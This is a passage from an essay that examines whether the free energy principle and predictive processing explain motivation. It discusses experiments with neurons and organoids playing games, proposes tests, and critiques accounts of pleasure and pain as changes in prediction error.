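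Ramstead and his co-authors nonetheless argue that the free energy principle has a special status, because using it amounts to applying the method of maximum entropy, a way to choose a probability distribution from limited information. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces should give each face a probability of one sixth. If she then learns that the average throw is 4.5, she should shift probability towards the higher numbers just enough to match that average, and assume nothing else. They conclude that a free energy model is the best available given what the modeller knows.

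That may be right, but the modeller needs correct information. If she has the wrong average for the die, the method will give her the wrong probabilities. Likewise, a model of a fox will be only as good as her information about what foxes seek.

Physics has principles like this too. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, fits any motion if you can choose the force afterwards. Physicists valued it because, combined with a short, fixed formula for gravity, it predicted the paths of planets, comets and cannonballs. A defender of the free energy principle could similarly hope for a short list of priors that explained an animal's behaviour in one setting and then predicted it in others. Sun and Firestone would accept this kind of test, since they suggest asking which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain.

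Byrnes doesn't object to the free energy principle being a tautology, since Fermat's Last Theorem also follows from axioms that mathematicians already accepted. He asks whether the principle is useful. Hamiltonian mechanics and Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to quantities that stay constant, are useful because physicists keep needing them, but Byrnes has never needed the free energy principle.

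He also points out that nobody would say that stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of" Hamiltonian mechanics, because Hamiltonian mechanics applies equally to things that don't burn hydrogen. For the same reason, he objects to saying that an agent learns a model of its surroundings *in order to* minimise free energy.

One defender answered Byrnes point by point on LessWrong and agreed that the principle is a tautology, under which even a rock "infers" the temperature of the air around it, but argued that active inference is a separate theory of agency, which the principle inspired but doesn't imply. This position seems sensible. Anyone who holds it can no longer use the argument from persistence to support a claim about motivation, and has to rely on experiments instead.

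Van de Cruys and colleagues promise testable predictions derived from an organism's initial expectations. These predictions would properly test the theory if researchers wrote down the expectations before they watched the animal. But Sun and Firestone complain that neither group of proponents who replied to them said what result should lower confidence in the theory.

Hohwy's own test is whether any brain areas do something other than pass on prediction errors. This concerns how brains process signals, so the result might not settle what motivates behaviour. A brain could pass on prediction errors in every area and use them to seek out more surprises, as Pathak's curious agent does.

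### Neurons that play Pong

The best-known attempt to test the theory by experiment used cultured neurons rather than a whole animal. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons grown on a chip and connected to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong, in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. Some of the cells came from the cortex of mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture at places and rates that depended on where the ball was. Activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

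When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same burst of pulses for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture got four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and then the ball set off in a random direction. The neurons received no reward like food. Kagan's team, which included Friston, reasoned that if neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, the culture should learn to hit the ball. This is a better test than most, because the researchers derived the prediction from the theory and assumed no preference except for predictable input. The test is also relevant to Christiano's algorithm B, in which low error is itself the goal.

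In the 101 sessions with mouse cells and the 138 with human cells, rallies were longer in the last fifteen minutes than in the first five. They didn't get longer when the chip held no cells, when resting cultures moved the paddle without any information about the ball, or when random noise moved the paddle.

The t-values for the improvement, 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells, correspond to fairly large gains of roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. But the sessions came from only 9 mouse cultures and 11 human ones, and sessions with the same culture aren't independent, so the result is probably less certain than the tiny p-values imply. The human cultures also began by playing worse than the controls, which left them more room to improve. Even after improving, the cultures played poorly. A LessWrong reader who looked at the plots put the average at about one hit per rally,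 which means hitting half the balls. The cultures also seemed to learn the game afresh in every session.

Another experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss.

| After a miss | Did rallies get longer during the session? | Later performance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable stimulation, then a random restart | Yes | Best |
| Silence, then a random restart | No | Middle |
| The ball bounces and play continues | No | Worst |

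Kagan and colleagues point out that the cultures did better the more unpredictable the consequences of a miss were. They also measured the entropy of the cultures' own activity as a stand-in for surprise. This entropy rose after unpredictable stimulation, as they had predicted, but it was even higher after silence. If the cultures were learning to avoid that kind of surprise, they should have learned at least as much from silence as from the stimulation. Kagan and colleagues describe the findings as supportive but "not conclusive".

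The unpredictable stimulation also lasted forty times as long as the burst after a hit, so the neurons might have learned to avoid stimulation whether or not it was predictable. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* (Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami, 2017) had already shown in simulations that simple networks can do this. *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents* explains that these networks strengthen a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaken it when the sending neuron fires just after.

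When stimulation makes a sensory neuron fire and a motor neuron fires next, the connection between them gets stronger. If the resulting movement ends the stimulation, the sensory neuron stops firing and the connection isn't weakened again. If a movement starts the stimulation, the sensory neuron fires just after the motor neuron, and the connection gets weaker. Movements that stop stimulation therefore become more likely, without the network having to predict anything. A simulated robot learned to avoid walls this way.

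This doesn't explain all of the Pong results. In the silent condition, a miss ended all stimulation for a while, so neurons that avoided stimulation should have learned to miss. But those cultures did slightly better than the ones that got no feedback. Kagan and colleagues mention another possibility, that the regular burst after a hit stabilises the connections between neurons. In that case the burst would work rather like a reward.

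Later work has made the experiment harder to interpret. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) discussed why many scientists had reacted badly to the paper. *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory* (Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi, 2024) described a gel with no cells that improved at Pong. Electric fields marked the ball's position, charged particles in the gel drifted towards them, and software put the paddle where the estimated current was strongest. Over 21 runs, the average rally grew from 4.3 hits to 5.1. Strong and colleagues describe the particles as reducing free energy, but this is the free energy of physics and chemistry, which doesn't measure how well anything predicts the ball.

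The gel shows that getting better at Pong isn't in itself a sign of avoiding surprise. But it doesn't explain why the neurons improved, because cultures that received the ball's position without any feedback didn't improve.

Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues compared kinds of feedback more directly, using a different task. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, they trained small clumps of mouse brain tissue, called organoids, to balance a pole on a simulated cart. When performance dropped, they did nothing, stimulated five neurons chosen at random, or stimulated a pair that a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose based on what had helped before. The organoids met a demanding standard in 2.3% of training periods with no stimulation, 4.4% with random stimulation and 22.8% with the algorithm. UC Santa Cruz (2026) announced a success rate of 46% for consistent training with the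 algorithm, and 4.5% for random training.

Random stimulation, which Robbins and colleagues based partly on the Pong study, improved balancing times a little compared with no stimulation. So neural tissue may learn something from unpredictable feedback. It learns much more from feedback that depends on what has worked, but in that case the algorithm supplies the goal of balancing the pole.

Proponents have stronger evidence about how neuronal cultures learn from input they can't influence. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) describes work in which a free energy model made quantitative predictions of how neurons' activity and connections would change as they learned. That is a demanding test, but it concerns perception and learning rather than choice. *Analyzing an organism’s sensors using Maximum Entropy (MaxEnt) models*, however, found no increase in other cultures' predictive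 ability over 20 hours of stimulation, and suggests the signal may simply have reverberated around the network.

### Results that would tell the theories apart

The Pong experiment could be much more informative if researchers changed the feedback. They could stimulate the same electrodes for the same length of time and at the same average rate after hits and misses, but irregularly after a hit and regularly after a miss. They would also have to restart the ball in the same direction each time, so that nothing unpredictable followed a miss. If neurons avoid unpredictability, the culture should learn to *miss*. If they only avoid stimulation, it should not come to favour hits or misses.

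A similar experiment would work with animals. Takahashi and colleagues' rats liked chocolate and vanilla milk about equally. Suppose one spout strictly alternates the two flavours and another gives them in random order, with the same amount in every drop, so that both give the same reward. Once a rat has learned how both spouts work, it has nothing left to learn from either, but the alternating one has an average surprisal of zero and the random one has 0.69. A rat that wants low prediction error should choose the alternating spout, while a rat that likes surprise for its own sake should choose the random one. A rat that cares only about milk, or about milk and learning, should have no lasting preference. Researchers could also make the alternating spout's drops smaller to see how much milk a rat would give up for predictability. If it gave up almost none, low error could hardly be its main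 motive.

The optimistic version of the theory needs a different test, because it allows animals to expect whatever they need. In this version, an optimistic prediction pulls a person's belief about her body towards the healthy state, as in the example of the cold woman. Researchers could measure how finely people can tell different degrees of fullness apart, to estimate sensory precision, and then pay them for accurate judgements of how full their stomachs are. If hunger strengthens the optimistic prediction and sensory precision stays the same, hungrier people should overestimate their fullness by an amount that can be calculated from the weighted-average formula. Models that keep preferences separate from beliefs don't predict this error. A proponent could reply that the brain also keeps an accurate estimate for answering such questions, but would then be accepting the two separate states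 that the Humean asked for.

Models based on expected free energy are the hardest to separate from reward maximisation, because the two can make identical predictions when the scale β is very large. At smaller values their predictions can differ, as they did for the two valleys. Researchers could estimate an animal's β from one set of choices between meals, then offer it a choice like the one between the valleys, with the same amount of information to be gained from each. They would have to keep the original estimate, because a modeller who could choose a new β after seeing where the animal went could explain either choice.

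## Are pleasure and suffering changes in prediction error?

People's reports of how they feel are also evidence of what they value, separate from their choices. Part of Worley's proposal was that small errors feel good and large ones feel bad. But someone who has sat in a warm, quiet office for three hours has very little prediction error of any kind, and usually doesn't feel especially good.

Some proponents of predictive processing think that valence depends on how fast prediction error is changing. On this view, an agent feels good while its error is falling and bad while it is rising, however much error there is.

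### Rates, expected rates and confidence

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as

−dF/dt

where F is variational free energy and t is time. Constant free energy is neutral, whether it is high or low. Each level of the brain's model has its own free energy, so the same event can be pleasant at one level and unpleasant at another.

They also define several emotions by whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. An agent hopes when its free energy is falling faster and faster, and is happy when the fall is slowing. It fears when its free energy is rising faster and faster, and is unhappy when the rise is slowing. These labels are partly stipulated, but in simulations the agent was more uncertain during hope and fear than during happiness and unhappiness. Psychologists would expect this result, even though uncertainty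 isn't part of the definitions.

Van de Cruys, in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (2017), starts from the same idea and draws on the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier to explain why walking down a street stirs very little emotion, even though it constantly reduces errors. He suggests that people learn to expect a certain rate of progress and have strong feelings only when they do better or worse than that.

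Casper Hesp and colleagues, in *Deeply Felt Affect* (2021), link valence to an agent's confidence in its plans. Suppose an animal has two plans, with expected free energies of 1 and 3 (lower is better), and thinks it equally likely to follow either. The average is 2. It then sees something that raises the probability of the better plan to 80%, so the average falls to 1.4. This fall of 0.6 is a positive "affective charge", which makes the animal more confident. If the evidence had favoured the worse plan by as much, the charge would have been −0.6. According to *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, it is still unclear which neural mechanisms could do this.

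### Six minutes with a crossword

Suppose a woman has been stuck on a crossword clue for some time, with a prediction error of 8. The table shows her error over six minutes.

| Minute | Error | Fall in error | Fall minus an expected fall of 1 | Change in the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | +3 | +3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
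| 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Worley's account predicts that she will feel best from the fourth minute onwards. Joffily and Coricelli define valence as the fall in error, so she feels best in the third minute, when she sees the answer, and neutral while she is stuck and once she has finished. Van de Cruys subtracts the progress she expected from that fall, so she is frustrated at the start and bored at the end.

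The last column follows Krupnik, who describes affective charge as positive when error reduction speeds up and negative when it slows down. This makes the fourth minute unpleasant, although she is still getting somewhere, whereas Joffily and Coricelli count a slowing fall as happiness. (The charge itself can't be read off a list of errors, because it also depends on how good the agent's plans are.)

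The general idea explains some familiar feelings quite well. A baby enjoys peek-a-boo until it fully expects the face to come back. A joke sets up an incongruity that seems hard to resolve, and the punchline resolves it much faster than the listener expected. Van de Cruys also uses the idea to explain why a habit brings little pleasure but is unpleasant to miss. Having the usual coffee leaves prediction error unchanged, while finding the jar empty raises it.

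If pleasure comes from a fall in prediction error, the brain has to compare errors within a single activity. Otherwise people could feel better just by switching to a more predictable one. As Van de Cruys notes, a robot that turned from a leaf blowing in the wind to a blank wall would sharply reduce its prediction error without learning anything. Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress avoids this problem because it compares errors on the same observation.

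### Asking gamblers how they feel

Joffily and Coricelli tested their account only in simulation. Their agent watched 320 outcomes of a slot machine whose odds sometimes changed, and relied more on recent outcomes when its valence was negative. It adapted to the changes about as well as a more complicated agent that explicitly estimated how changeable the odds were. So a brain could make good use of such a signal, but the simulation provides no evidence about whether the signal is what people feel.

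Van de Cruys cites indirect evidence from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. This is harder when the word is "red" and the ink is blue. After only seeing such a mismatch, people are quicker to judge other words as negative, which suggests that the mismatch is slightly unpleasant. But Schouppe and colleagues found in 2014 that after people had solved a mismatched item, they showed more positive feeling than after an easy one. This fits the theory that falling prediction error feels good, but it also fits the simpler idea that people like succeeding at something difficult, since they had been asked to get the answers right.

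Researchers have much more direct evidence about reward. In 2014, Robb Rutledge and colleagues asked people how happy they were as they chose between certain amounts of money and gambles. There were 26 people in the laboratory and 18,420 playing on their phones. *Stronger coupling of emotional instability with reward processing in borderline personality disorder* describes a later version with 150 choices, in which people rated their happiness from 1 to 100 after every two or three. The model that Rutledge's group fitted to the ratings was

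happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲCRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲEVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲRPEⱼ

Here CR is a guaranteed reward the person chose, EV is the average return of a gamble she chose, and RPE is the reward-prediction error when she learned the result. The sums run over all trials j up to the current trial t, and γ is between 0 and 1, so older trials count for less.

Suppose a gamble pays 10 or nothing with equal probability. A win gives a reward-prediction error of +5 and a loss gives −5, and people become happier after a win and less happy after a loss. But both results have the same surprisal, 0.69 nats, and resolve the same uncertainty. If happiness depended only on how well people had predicted the result, winning and losing should feel the same.

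*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that raising dopamine levels with a drug strengthened the effect of reward-prediction errors on happiness. It contrasts this result with studies of perception, where successful prediction tends to go with positive feelings. The findings are compatible. When people are just looking at pictures, making sense of them may be all that is at stake, but a gambler has a much stronger reason to care about the outcome.

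*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) reports the best result for the proponents. In the 2014 gambles, the size of the prize affected the error, but people knew the odds and so had nothing to learn from the result. Blain and Rutledge used a task in which people had to learn the odds, and made the size of a reward independent of its probability. Happiness followed the *probability* prediction error, the part of the error that helps a person learn, and not the reward-prediction error. If an option has a 70% chance of winning, a win gives a probability error of +0.3 whether the prize is 20 points or 80.

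This suggests that momentary happiness is more closely related to learning than to earnings. But whether happiness rises or falls still depends on whether the person wins. If she gave a win a 30% chance, it has a probability error of +0.7 and a surprisal of 1.20. If she gave it a 90% chance, it has a probability error of +0.1 and a surprisal of 0.11. Blain and Rutledge's finding implies that the more surprising win should make her happier. A proponent can say that the win fulfils a deeper expectation of doing well, but the experiment didn't measure that expectation.

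Other people's results also affect happiness. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that unequal outcomes made people less happy on average, even when the inequality was in their favour. In two studies described in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, a person's own latest reward accounted for 16% and 20% of the variation in happiness and a partner's reward for 5% and 6%, so most of the variation had some other source.

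### Pain that surprises nobody

A man whose back has hurt every day for ten years expects it to hurt when he wakes up, and it does. Joffily and Coricelli's definition counts such unchanging pain as neutral, which is clearly wrong.

Van de Cruys replies that pain can never become an expected state at every level of the brain, however well the person predicts it. Tissue damage violates a fixed expectation that the body is intact, much like the optimistic predictions about temperature and hunger. (A lot of chronic pain persists without continuing tissue damage, so the fixed expectation might have to be that nothing hurts.)

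Because the expectation is fixed, there is always an error, but a constant error has a rate of change of zero, whether the error is 8 or 1. Van de Cruys's reply would explain the man's suffering if valence depended on the *amount* of error, as Worley thought, but in the newer theory it depends on the rate of change instead, in order to explain boredom and delight.

An appeal to expected progress would work better. If the man's brain expects his back to improve by a certain amount each day, every day without improvement is a disappointment. But Van de Cruys suggests that people adjust their expected rates to experience, which helps keep their feelings within a certain range. On this account, after ten years the man should have stopped expecting to get better and his pain should have stopped bothering him. To avoid this result, the explanation would have to treat the expected rate of recovery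 as one more prediction that he can't revise.

His pain probably varies during the day, but this does little to help the theory. Joffily and Coricelli's valence, summed over any period, equals the free energy at the start minus the free energy at the end. Suppose his free energy rises from 8 to 12 every morning and returns to 8 by the evening. The morning contributes −4 and the afternoon +4, so the day as a whole is neutral. Someone who suffers a severe burn and makes a full recovery would likewise have had as much pleasure as pain. A proponent could say that sudden changes feel stronger than gradual ones, so the burn outweighs the slow recovery. That is plausible, but it adds a rule to the theory and still gives the wrong answer for pain that stays the same.

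Hesp and colleagues can better explain lasting misery, because their agent also keeps a running estimate of how well its plans are likely to work out. This estimate could stay low for years in someone whose every plan leads to more pain. But such misery would consist in how bad the person's prospects are, rather than in whether they are changing.

The happiness model also represents lasting feelings, with the constant w₀. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats this constant as a person's baseline mood and tests whether it is related to symptoms of depression. The model includes the constant because errors and rewards in the task don't account for everything people report, so the model doesn't explain why one person's baseline is lower than another's.

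Expected pleasures raise a similar problem. The fifth spoonful of a familiar ice cream tastes almost exactly as predicted, but it is still pleasant. Van de Cruys can say that the pleasure comes from a fall in bodily prediction error, which correctly implies that food is more pleasant when one is hungry. But diet drinks supply almost no energy, and people who have drunk them for years still enjoy the sweetness. If their brains still predict energy from sweetness, years of contrary evidence have failed to correct that prediction.

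Bad news can also reduce uncertainty. Suppose a patient's tests raise the probability that she has a serious illness from 50% to 75% and then to 95%. Her uncertainty, measured by entropy, falls from 0.69 to 0.56 and then to 0.20. It would have fallen by the same amount if the tests had lowered the probability to 25% and then to 5%. Some people feel relieved to get a diagnosis after years of unexplained symptoms, so reducing uncertainty may have some value, but we wouldn't expect her to feel equally good in both cases.

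Joffily and Coricelli answer with the example of a cyclist riding straight at a pedestrian. The bicycle moves as the pedestrian predicts, which is pleasant at the levels of the brain's model that deal with moving objects. But at other levels, its approach violates the expectation that walking down the street is safe. They explain a pleasant surprise in the same way. When an old friend who lives far away turns up at the door, the visit violates expectations about where the friend is but fulfils a more abstract expectation about being close to people one loves.

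### Where the sign comes from

This answer requires the pedestrian to keep predicting safety even after seeing the bicycle. Suppose two football fans support opposite teams but agree that the home side has a 60% chance of winning. If the home side wins, one fan is delighted and the other is miserable, even though their forecasts were equally accurate and they saw the same match. To explain this, the theorist must give each fan an optimistic prediction that their own team will win, which is hard to tell apart from a desire.

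Joffily and Coricelli more or less accept this, since they compare desires to the predictions that higher levels of the brain send down. They also recognise that such a flexible scheme may be hard to falsify, and reply that researchers should test it using a particular model of the person. That is fair if the researchers specify the model in advance. Otherwise, they can always find one level at which an event fulfilled an expectation and another at which it violated one.

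Hesp's model needs preferences before it can calculate affective charge. Affective charge depends on the expected free energy of the agent's plans, which modellers calculate using the preferences in C. Krupnik adds that rising affective charge is a default expectation, so any feeling agent expects to feel good. That might explain why people would rather feel good than bad, but it doesn't explain why a burn feels bad.

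*Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) identifies valence with "goal-relative prediction error" and denies that it is the same as surprise. Someone who receives a windfall is very surprised and feels good, while someone who expects a large penalty and gets it is hardly surprised and feels bad. These examples support the distinction, but the second is also awkward for Berg's account. Its formula for evaluation in reinforcement learning is the temporal-difference error, which is zero when a fully expected penalty arrives. The penalty is bad because the outcome is far from what the person wants, not because of any error in predicting it.

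Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, also think that computing prediction errors can't by itself account for the evaluative side of emotion, so they add value judgements. One can agree that something is missing without accepting that value judgements are the right addition.

### Feeling good and being moved

Even a correct theory of valence might not be a theory of motivation. The agent that watched the slot machine never chose anything. Its valence affected how fast it learned, and the same mechanism would have worked equally well in an agent that acted for reward or to satisfy a fixed set of bodily needs. Van de Cruys says the kind of system he describes doesn't aim to have positive feelings as often as possible.

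In ordinary life, people can also be strongly motivated to do things they don't enjoy. A parent who gets up at three in the morning to feed a baby may feel awful the whole time and never consider staying in bed. Addiction is a more extreme case, in which people can keep wanting something after they have stopped liking it.

Feelings probably do influence action in less direct ways. *How mood tunes prediction* suggests that a person's general sense of how life is going depends on how she expects her free energy to change. If she expects things to get worse whatever she does, she has little reason to try anything, even if she badly wants to get better. Her low mood could then explain why she stays in bed, but we couldn't tell what she would do if her mood lifted without knowing what she wants.
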